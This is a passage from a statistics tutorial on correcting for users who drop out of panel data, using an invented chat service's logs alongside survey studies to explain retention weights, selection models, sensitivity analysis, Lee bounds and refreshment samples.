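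This lets weights correct for some departures that user fixed effects cannot. Suppose that in month 2, 200 of 1,000 users rise by 0.10 and the others stay the same. By month 3, half of those 200 have left, everyone else has stayed, and nobody's habits have changed since month 2. The remaining 900 users have risen by an average of 0.011 since month 1. If the retention model includes the change from month 1 to month 2, each of the 100 remaining users who rose counts twice, and the estimate is the correct 0.02. A change that happens as a user leaves, and so never appears in the log, would violate the assumption.

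Every kind of user must also have some chance of staying, a condition statisticians call positivity. Suppose 100 of the 500 work-oriented users are programmers, and all of them leave for a coding tool. Another 100 work-oriented users also leave, so 300 remain. A model that includes only user type gives each of them the usual weight of 1.67, which looks normal even though none of them resembles a programmer.

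With occupation in the model, the 300 get a weight of 1.33 and all the weights add up to 900, 100 short of the original thousand. The analyst should then limit the claim to users who weren't programmers. The same problem arises when a service closes in a country or removes the feature that one group came for.

### Signs that the weights are failing

When positivity nearly fails, some weights become very large. In the invented cohort that keeps 60% of its work-oriented users and 90% of its casual ones each month, about two work-oriented users remain after a year. Each would have a weight of about 276, compared with 3.2 for a casual user, so half of the estimate would depend on those two users' behavior.

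The effective sample size measures this loss of information:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted users who would give about the same precision. For the two-month example it is 720, so weighting the 750 stayers loses little precision. For the cohort after a year it is about 7, although 159 people remain. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) works through an HIV study in which one comparison group of 68 people had an effective sample size of only 34.7 after weighting.

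A common remedy is to cap the weights. *Impact of a Mental Health Consultation Program on Child Psychosocial Development* trimmed them at the 1st and 99th percentiles. Capping makes the estimate less erratic but moves it towards the unweighted one. If the analyst capped the year-old cohort's weights at 50, its two work-oriented users would stand in for 100 people instead of about 500. If the rise was 0.10 among work-oriented users and zero among casual ones, the estimate would be 0.017 instead of 0.05.

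The tutorial also applies overlap weights, which emphasise people who could easily have ended up in either group, and raises the 34.7 to 57.5. But these weights change whom the result describes. In the two-month example, they would favour users whose chance of staying was closest to even and give a change of 0.073, which may be precise but describes neither the stayers nor the original thousand.

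Even when no weight looks extreme, the analyst should check that the weighted stayers resemble the original users in month 1, when everyone was present. In the example, the stayers' month 1 average is 0.48 without weights and 0.45 with them, which matches the original users' average. Researchers often divide the gap between the two groups' averages by the standard deviation, here 0.15, and treat a result below 0.1 as negligible. Weighting reduces the result from 0.2 to zero. Checking a behaviour that the retention model didn't use, such as message length, is also useful, because a remaining gap there shows that the model has left something out.

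Good balance means only that the remaining users resemble the original ones. *Quantifying and adjusting for selection biases* tested this in a Norwegian study of families, using registers covering the whole national population. Attrition weights reduced the average gap between remaining and original participants from 0.09 standard deviations to 0.02. The weighted group still differed from the general population by 0.16, because the original participants weren't representative of it. Similarly, weighting can't make a chat service's first thousand users representative of the public.

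*Integration of former child and adolescent study participants* describes weights that brought the makeup of a group of young adults close to that of an earlier health survey's sample, but increased uncertainty. It also questions whether the earlier survey's information, much of it old and some supplied by parents, could predict who would take part now. An analyst who predicts this year's departures from the profiles users filled in at sign-up has the same problem.

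### Doubly robust estimation

A retention model can be wrong, for example because it omits an interaction between two traits. Doubly robust estimation adds a model that predicts each user's change from their history, and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is correct. Bang and Robins (2005) trace the method to estimators that Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao proposed in 1994 and credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing in 1999 that such an estimator is doubly robust.

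Let mᵢ be the predicted change for user i, and let Rᵢ be 1 if the user stayed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all original users of

mᵢ + (Rᵢ / pᵢ)(Δxᵢ − mᵢ).

Everyone contributes a prediction, including those who left, and the weighted stayers correct the predictions' errors. Suppose the prediction model wrongly gives 0.04 for everybody, but the retention model is right. The correction is

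[500 × (0.10 − 0.04) + 500 × (0 − 0.04)] / 1,000 = 0.01,

which brings the estimate to 0.05. If instead the predictions are right and the retention model wrongly gives everyone a 75% chance of staying, the stayers have no errors to correct and the predictions alone average 0.05. With both models wrong in these ways, the estimate is 0.04, no better than the unweighted one.

The method protects against a badly specified model, but not against missing information. Both models use the same recorded history, so both still depend on departure being ignorable given that history.

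### An income survey that lost half its members

Fitzgerald and colleagues provide unusually good evidence on how much weighting matters, because they could compare a panel that had lost many of its members with an outside survey. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics began annual interviews in 1968 with about 18,000 people in 4,800 families. It lost 12% of these people by the second year and then around 3% a year. By 1989, 51% had left, or 45% excluding people known to have died.

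Those who left differed markedly from those who stayed. Among male household heads aged 25 to 64, those who stayed throughout averaged $21,345 (in 1982 dollars) in labour income in 1968, compared with $17,011 for the others. About 32% of those who stayed had fewer than 12 years of schooling, compared with 53% of the others.

The average wage of male heads in the 1989 sample was nevertheless close to that in the Current Population Survey, a large government survey that draws new samples.

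| Estimate for male heads in 1989 | Average wage |
|---|---|
| Panel, with the original 1968 weights | $23,645 |
| Panel, with weights adjusted for departures | $23,481 |
| Current Population Survey | $22,970 |

Adjusting the weights closed about a quarter of the $675 gap. Part of the rest may be unrelated to people leaving the panel, because the panel excluded families who had immigrated since 1968. In census data, including those immigrants lowers the average wage by $343.

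The weights had little effect because the recorded traits did little to predict who left. The fullest models of departure scored at most about 0.07 on a scale where 1 would be perfect prediction. Logs from a chat service may predict departures better, since people often visit less before they leave. The weights could then have a larger effect, but they would also vary more between users.

Fitzgerald and colleagues say the panel also stayed representative because many of the initial differences faded. Of the men aged 25 to 40 in 1968 who were still in the panel in 1989, 95% had been married at the start, compared with 83% in the outside survey. By 1989 the figures were 86% and 80%.

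That is reassuring for estimating the marriage rate in 1989, but not for estimating how much the rate changed. The rate fell by 9 points among the men who stayed and by only 3 points in the outside survey. The two surveys may not cover quite the same kinds of men, but the example shows that a panel can give a good average for each later year and a poor estimate of change. An analyst studying users' preferences usually wants the change, so it is especially important that the weighted stayers match the original users in the first period.

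Fitzgerald and colleagues see a related risk for studies of instability. Men with more variable earnings and more frequent changes in marital status were more likely to leave, so those who remained probably led steadier lives than the population as a whole. No outside survey that followed individuals was available to measure the size of this bias.

### Weights in an app and two online experiments

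In *Digital Augmentation of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 for Obesity Management*, Davey, Dabash and colleagues (2026) give estimates with and without statistical weighting. They studied 8,148 people in Mosh, an Australian weight-loss programme that prescribes drugs such as semaglutide and offers an optional app. About a quarter never reported a usable body weight after the first day, and the main analysis at day 180 included only 1,001 people.

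Davey and colleagues compared people who had used the app or related support at least once with people who took only the medication. They used age, gender, ethnicity, starting body mass index, type of drug and whether the person used the app to model each person's chance of having a recorded weight. They calculated odds ratios for losing at least 5%, 10% and 15% of starting weight, where 1 would mean that both groups had the same odds of losing that much.

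| Day | Odds ratios without weights | Odds ratios with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.70 to 1.40 | 0.71 to 1.42 |
| 180 | 1.97 to 2.22 | 2.03 to 2.40 |

Weighting hardly changed the results and, if anything, slightly increased the app's apparent advantage at day 180. In a related analysis of weight over time, the statistical weights ranged from 0.81 to 1.69 after trimming, so a few people didn't dominate the results. Davey and colleagues conclude that the findings were reasonably robust under the weighting's assumptions.

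Those assumptions are hard to meet here because the model left out how much weight people had already lost. Someone who has lost nothing after two months may well stop taking part, and people of the same age, sex and starting weight who are doing better are poor stand-ins for them. Participants were asked to report their weight about once a month, so the model could have included early results for those who had reported any. The weighted and unweighted figures are similar, which shows that the traits in the model made little difference, but this is much weaker evidence about the effect of disappointing early results.

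Weighting also can't correct for how people were classified into the two groups. 48% of those classed as medication-only reported no later weight, compared with 14% of app users. People who left in the first week had little time to open the app, so they were more likely to be classed as medication-only. Davey and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as associations.

*Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) used a better set of predictors in an experiment where some people talked with a chatbot representing the other political side. Of 1,104 people invited back after a week, 924 returned, with slightly fewer from that group than from the group given a comparison chat. The retention model included each person's initial warmth towards the other side, and warmth was the outcome under study. The weights ranged from 0.85 to 2.37 and left the estimated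 effect after one week essentially unchanged. Returners and non-returners had started with similar warmth, so the weights had little to correct.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on an online platform, handled departures differently. Some of its outcomes, such as time spent on the platform, are zero for users who have left, so no values are missing, unlike with a personal share. The experiment also changed how likely users were to leave, but this difference disappeared after controlling for their recorded characteristics. That makes ignorable departure more believable, although users with the same recorded characteristics may still leave for different reasons, including a change in preferences.

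## When users leave because their preferences changed

Retention weights use the users who stayed to represent users with the same recorded history who left. The weights fail when a user's preferences change and she leaves before the log records the change. For example, a user who talks to an assistant mainly about work might start wanting to discuss personal matters, prefer a rival assistant for them, and move all her conversations there. Her record on the old service would then look like that of any other work-oriented user who left.

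Suppose that half of the 500 work-oriented users of the invented chat service would become more personal by 0.20 in month 2, but 60% of that half leave before they do. The other half wouldn't change, and 20% of them leave. Casual users wouldn't change either, and 10% of them leave.

| Group | Users in month 1 | Change if they stay | Left | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-oriented, changing | 250 | +0.20 | 150 | 100 |
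| Work-oriented, not changing | 250 | 0 | 50 | 200 |
| Casual | 500 | 0 | 50 | 450 |

If everyone had stayed, the average would have risen by 250 × 0.20 / 1,000 = 0.05. Among the 750 who stayed, it rose by 100 × 0.20 / 750 = 0.027, and a regression with user fixed effects gives the same figure. Retention weights by user type help only a little. The average among the 300 work-oriented users who stayed rose by 0.067, and they are weighted to represent 500 people, so the weighted change is 500 × 0.067 / 1,000 = 0.033.

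The usual checks don't detect the problem. The weighted stayers averaged 0.45 in month 1, the same as the original thousand, and no weight is larger than 1.67. Tests for selective staying also find nothing, because the log shows no change before anyone left. More generally, Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013) state in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies* that nobody can tell from a panel alone whether departures have biased it.

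Shorter periods sometimes help. If people typically take two weeks to leave after their habits change, a weekly panel will record the change, and the retention model can use it. If they leave the same day, no choice of period will help.

### Modelling behaviour and departure together

A selection model has one equation for users' behaviour and another for whether they stay, and allows the unmeasured influences on the two to be related. Jerry Hausman and David Wise published a well-known early example in 1979 for the Gary Income Maintenance Experiment, which tested a guaranteed income for poor families. Participants with high wages received no payments, so they had less reason to stay in the study, and their earnings were also the outcome being studied. Hausman and Wise (1985), in *Technical Problems in Social Experimentation*, describe this as a general risk in such experiments, because people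 whom a programme doesn't affect may be the most likely to drop out.

A common version, which the economist James Heckman proposed, first estimates each group's probability of staying and then uses it to correct the equation for behaviour. If the unmeasured influences on changing and staying follow a joint bell curve, the average change among a group's stayers is

m + kλ.

Here m is the average change that the analyst wants, and k measures how closely changing is related to staying. The term λ depends only on the group's retention rate, and is 0.64 when 60% stay and 0.20 when 90% stay. Two groups with different retention rates give two equations, which is enough to find m and k. For the work-oriented and casual users of the invented service, these are

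m + 0.64k = 0.067 and m + 0.20k = 0.

The solution is k = 0.15 and m = −0.03. The model's estimate is therefore that users became less personal by 0.03, when they actually became more personal by 0.05. The uncorrected estimate of 0.027 was much closer.

The error comes from assuming that user type affects only whether people leave, when the two types' preferences also change by different amounts. To avoid it, the analyst needs a variable that affects whether users leave but is unrelated to how their preferences change. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, looked for such a variable in data on Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, and found none he could defend. Sex, race, education and criminal record all predicted who had a job, but each could also affect wages.

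Without such a variable, the model relies on the shape of the data. Diggle and Kenward (1994), in *Informative Drop‐Out in Longitudinal Data Analysis*, combine a linear model of repeated measurements with a logistic regression that lets the chance of dropping out depend on the missing measurement. Roughly, if the analyst assumes that changes follow a bell curve and the stayers include too few large rises, the fitted model implies that people with large rises left. But the stayers would look the same if large rises had been rare to begin with and people had left at random.

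Diggle and Kenward applied the model to two studies of dairy cows and a depression trial. They found evidence in all three that dropping out depended on unseen values, and in two the evidence was fairly strong. In one of the cow studies, on the udder infection mastitis, the evidence later turned out to come from two unusual animals.

Correcting for departures sometimes changes the estimates little. Kniesner and Ziliak (1996), in *The Importance of Sample Attrition in Life Cycle Labor Supply Estimation*, note that Hausman and Wise's main estimate for Gary didn't change when they modelled departures. Kniesner and Ziliak found much the same for men's working hours in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics. The choice of wage measure mattered more than the treatment of departures, because individual fixed effects had already removed most of the bias from departures.

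That is somewhat reassuring, but it may not apply to chat services. Many people probably quit an assistant because they no longer want what it offers, whereas a change in working hours rarely makes someone quit a survey.

### Assuming a value for the leavers

A sensitivity analysis doesn't try to estimate what the leavers would have done. The analyst assumes a value, calculates the result, and repeats this for other values. If d is the average change among the 250 leavers, the change for the original thousand is

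0.75 × 0.027 + 0.25 × d = 0.02 + 0.25d.

In the example, the true d is 0.12, which gives a total of 0.05. The analyst can't know this, but she can work out that the total would be zero if d were −0.08. The work-oriented stayers rose by 0.067, the casual ones didn't change, and nobody in the log fell. If the leavers had fallen by 0.08 on average, they would have moved in the opposite direction from everyone else who changed. So she can be fairly confident that the original users would have become more personal, but much less confident about how much.

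The number multiplying d is the fraction of users who left. If only 5% had left, even a badly wrong guess for d would hardly change the result. In the earlier cohort, 159 of the thousand users remained after a year, so the result would be 0.159 times the stayers' change plus 0.841 times a guess.

The analyst can instead make an assumption about how a change in preferences affects the odds of leaving, which are the number of users who left divided by the number who stayed. For work-oriented users, the odds are 150/100 = 1.5 among those who changed and 50/200 = 0.25 among those who didn't, so a change multiplied the odds by six. The log shows only that 100 work-oriented stayers changed, 200 didn't, and another 200 users left. If changes are always either 0.20 or zero and casual users don't change, every row of the table fits those numbers exactly.

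| A change multiplies the odds of leaving by | Work-oriented leavers who had changed | Average change for the original thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 29 | 0.026 |
| 1 (departure is ignorable) | 67 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.044 |
| 6 (the truth) | 150 | 0.050 |

This version suits readers who know more about why people leave than about what those people would have typed if they had stayed. A product manager may not know d, but may be able to say whether a user who takes up personal conversations is twice or ten times as likely to leave.

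### Allowing a whole range

Bounds are the lowest and highest results that a stated range of assumptions allows. If the leavers' average change was between −0.10 and 0.20, the change for the original thousand was between −0.005 and 0.07. This range extends slightly below zero, so an analyst who accepts that assumption can't rule out that users became slightly less personal.

She can use the limits of the measure instead of choosing a range. The leavers averaged 0.36 in month 1 and a share must be between 0 and 1, so their average can't have fallen by more than 0.36 or risen by more than 0.64. The total is then between −0.07 and 0.18. This interval is 0.25 wide, which is the fraction of users who left, regardless of how many users the service has.

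These intervals are often too wide to support a conclusion. Lee calculated one for the effect of Job Corps on wages four years after people applied, when more than 40% of applicants had no job and so no wage. The effect could have been anything from −0.75 to 0.80 on a logarithmic scale. The economist Grogger studied experiments that rely on a single state's records, in which people who move away look like people who earn nothing. When he allowed for this, the apparently large effects of one welfare reform became ambiguous.

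A narrower range needs to be justified. If people leave because their preferences changed, the leavers may have changed more than any group that stayed, so an analyst can't safely assume that their change lies between the largest fall and the largest rise among groups of stayers. In the example, the work-oriented stayers rose by 0.067, while the leavers would have risen by 0.12.

### Lee's bounds

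Lee found a way to get much narrower bounds when there is a randomly chosen comparison group. In the Job Corps study, only some applicants were allowed to enter the programme. Four years later, about 61% of them had jobs, compared with about 57% of the comparison group. If the programme never kept anyone out of work, about 6.8% of the workers in the first group had jobs because of it. The rest would have worked anyway, like the workers in the comparison group.

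Nobody can tell which workers make up the 6.8%, but removing them would raise the average wage most if they were the lowest-paid and lower it most if they were the highest-paid. Lee therefore tried both cases, comparing the remaining workers with the comparison group each time. Removing the lowest-paid 6.8% gave an upper bound of 0.093 on the programme's effect, and removing the highest-paid 6.8% gave a lower bound of −0.019. So the programme changed the wages of people who would have worked anyway by between about −2% and +10%.

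The width of these bounds depends much more on the difference between the two groups' employment rates than on how many wages are missing. At week 90, more than half of the wages were missing, but the lower and upper bounds were 4.2% and 4.3%.

A company that runs a chat service could withhold a new feature from a random half of 2,000 users. Suppose 800 of the users with the feature stay, and 750 of those without it. In month 2, half of the 800 have a personal share of 0.60 and the other half have 0.30, so they average 0.45. The 750 users without the feature average 0.42.

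If the feature never drives anyone away, it kept 50 of the 800. Removing the 50 with the highest shares gives

(350 × 0.60 + 400 × 0.30) / 750 = 0.44,

and removing the 50 with the lowest gives 0.46. Among users who would have stayed with or without the feature, it therefore raised the personal share by between 0.02 and 0.04.

The comparison group is essential because the number of users to remove depends on the difference between two retention rates. A log of one group before and after a change has only one retention rate, so it can't show how many users stayed because of the change.

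The bounds also depend heavily on the assumption that the feature affects staying in only one direction. A feature for personal conversations might keep some casual users and annoy some programmers into leaving. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that allows for both effects, as long as the retention rates with and without the feature add up to more than 100%. If 300 of the 750 users without the feature have a share of 0.60 and the rest 0.30, that method gives bounds of −0.08 and 0.16.

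Even when their assumptions hold, the bounds can mix two effects. *Horowitz-Manski-Lee Bounds with Multilayered Sample Selection* considers training programmes that move people into different firms. In its examples, Lee's bounds can lie entirely above zero while the bounds on the effect within firms are tight around zero. The programme may then have raised pay by moving people to better-paying firms. Similarly, a feature might move users from a chat service's website to its phone app, where people ask more personal questions, without changing what anyone asks on either one.

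### Asking people who have left

A survey of leavers can replace some of the guessing. Suppose 100 of the 250 leavers reply, and their answers imply an average rise of 0.12. The other 150 would then have to have fallen by 0.21 on average to bring the total to zero, a much larger fall than the earlier −0.08.

People's own estimates of how they use an assistant won't match a classifier's count of their messages. The service should therefore ask the same questions of some users who stayed, whose messages it can still classify, and use the relationship between their answers and their counts to convert the answers of users who left into comparable counts.

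The larger problem is that people who reply may differ from those who don't. Hausman and Wise give an example from the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine. In the areas that used a placebo, there were 81 cases of polio per 100,000 among children whose parents agreed to take part but who received the placebo, and 54 per 100,000 among children who were not inoculated. Neither group had the vaccine, so agreeing to take part was related to the risk of polio. Former users who still like the service, or are angry with it, may likewise be more willing to reply. The analyst can reduce this problem by paying a few dozen randomly chosen non-responders to answer.

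Economists have tested how much it matters to trace people who leave a survey. The Current Population Survey doesn't follow people who move house, but another American government survey with nearly the same design does. In *Attrition Bias in Economic Relationships Estimated with Matched CPS Files*, Neumark and Kawaguchi (2001) used the second survey to measure the bias from losing movers in the first. The bias was negligible for estimates of how union membership affects wages, and statistically significant but modest for estimates of the wage premium that comes with marriage. People often move when they marry, which may explain why the marriage estimate was more biased.

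### People who come back

The log contains some evidence about leavers who later return. Suppose 50 of the 250 leavers return in month 4, and their personal share is 0.04 higher than in month 1. If all 250 leavers had changed by that amount, the total would be 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.03.

An estimate of how much leavers' preferences changed is too low if it is based on users who later returned, because returning users differ from those who leave for good. Someone who left because she no longer wanted what the service offered is likely to return only if she wants it again, and by then much of the change may have disappeared. The analyst can check whether people who were away for three months had changed more than people who were away for one month. If so, people who never return have probably changed even more.

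Services can also encourage people to return. The American National Election Study raised its payments to people who had dropped out of its 2008 panel to encourage them to take part in later interviews. In a panel with three rounds of interviews, some people miss the second round and return for the third. Deng and colleagues show that an analyst can use these people's answers to estimate whether missing a round is associated with different answers later. The analyst still doesn't know what they would have said in the second round. On a chat service, people who are paid to return might also type whatever earns them the payment.

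### Fresh samples of the original population

Survey researchers sometimes add a refreshment sample, a group of new people drawn at random from the original population and interviewed alongside the remaining panel. It includes the kinds of people who have dropped out of the panel, because its members have not been in the study long enough to tire of it.

With a good fresh sample, we can estimate the average change without a model of leaving. In the invented service, the original thousand users averaged 0.45 in month 1. If a fresh sample shows that this population would have averaged 0.50 in month 2, the change is 0.05. Since the stayers account for 0.02 of it, the leavers' average must have risen by 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12.

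The sample has to be fairly large. With 100 people, the standard error of the average would be about 0.012 even if each person's share were known exactly. The standard error of the leavers' change would be four times as large, about 0.05.

Learning which leavers changed is harder. Suppose that, out of 100 leavers, 40 had mostly personal conversations in month 1 and 60 would have in month 2 if they had stayed. Perhaps 20 people switched from mostly work to mostly personal conversations and nobody else changed. Or perhaps all 100 switched, 60 from work to personal and 40 from personal to work. The panel and the fresh sample are consistent with both possibilities.

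*Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows that adding a fresh sample makes it possible to determine how leaving depends on both earlier and later behaviour, provided that the two have additive effects on the log-odds of staying, with no interaction between them. The model can therefore describe a service that people leave when they become more personal. It can't fully describe one that people leave whenever their habits change in either direction, because the effect of being personal in month 2 would then depend on whether they were personal in month 1.

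Deng and colleagues tested the model of Hirano and colleagues on 500 simulated data sets, each with 10,000 people in the panel and 5,000 in the fresh sample. Whether people stayed depended on both their earlier and their later answers. For one group, the true chance of answering yes in the second round was 57%. The model of Hirano and colleagues estimated it correctly, while a model that assumed ignorable departure gave 63%, and the approach of Hausman and Wise, in which only the later answer affects staying, gave 61%. But when Deng and colleagues added an interaction between the two answers to the simulation, the model of Hirano and colleagues gave 53%. They suggest repeating the analysis with several plausible values for the interaction, which is again a sensitivity analysis.

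A chat service can't draw a fresh sample from its own current log, because everyone active in month 2 hasn't left. It would have to sample its month 1 accounts and find out what those people do now, on whatever service they use. This survey would cover both leavers and stayers, and it would face the same problem of people not replying. An outside panel that records people's use of every assistant would be better, if it also shows who was using this service in month 1. A sample of the general public in month 2 wouldn't work, because it represents a different population.

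### Events that keep some users for unrelated reasons

An event that affects whether people stay, but not what they want, can reveal something about those who would otherwise have left. A randomly assigned discount is the cleanest example. Suppose the invented service offers a discount to a random half of a large group of users like the original thousand, and the offer halves departures of every kind. Of every thousand users who get the offer, 875 stay instead of 750.

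| | Stayed, per 1,000 | Average change of stayers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the offer | 750 | 0.027 |
| With the offer | 875 | 0.040 |

The stayers' changes add up to 20 without the offer and 35 with it. The 125 extra stayers must therefore account for the difference of 15, an average rise of 0.12 each. An analyst can calculate this from the log alone, provided that the offer drives nobody away and doesn't affect what people ask.

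The result still covers only the people the offer kept, and they may differ from the 125 who left anyway. Someone who stays for a discount was probably less determined to go. In the example the two groups are alike, so applying 0.12 to both gives the correct total of 0.05. An analyst who doesn't want to assume the groups are alike can apply the earlier range of −0.10 to 0.20 to only those who still left. The total is then between 0.0225 and 0.06, which no longer includes zero.

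Accidental events are harder to defend. A fault that locks out users of one brand of phone affects retention, but those users' preferences may already have been changing differently from everyone else's. Many deliberate attempts to keep people also fail the condition. An email that reminds users how well the assistant plans holidays will keep some of them, but also lead them to plan holidays.

### Whether a leaver still has a personal share

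Lee separates two reasons a person's wage may be missing from the data. The person may earn a wage that the researchers failed to record but could find with more effort, or may have no job and so no wage.

If a user of a chat service moves to a rival assistant, a survey or an outside panel could measure her personal share there. That share may differ from what it would have been on the old service, because people use the two products for different requests. If the rival comes with her phone, she may ask it about recipes and bus times, which she would never have asked the old one about. A user who has given up assistants has no personal share, so the example's rise of 0.20 may not have a clear meaning for her.

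Some analysts therefore limit their claims to people who would have stayed in any case. In a study of a redesign's effect, these are the users who would have stayed both with and without it, so their personal share exists under both versions. Lee's bounds apply to this group. He points out that, under his assumptions, it is the only group for which the data provide any information about the effect. Nobody can list its members, because each user experiences only one version of the service.

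This group is the right one for estimating how a redesign will affect loyal users, but it can be a bad choice for judging harm. If a redesign changes what some people want and they leave because of it, a claim restricted to this group excludes the people the redesign affected most, and a company could truthfully report almost no effect. Anyone who restricts a claim this way should also publish how many users left under each version, which can be compared without knowing what those users would have typed.
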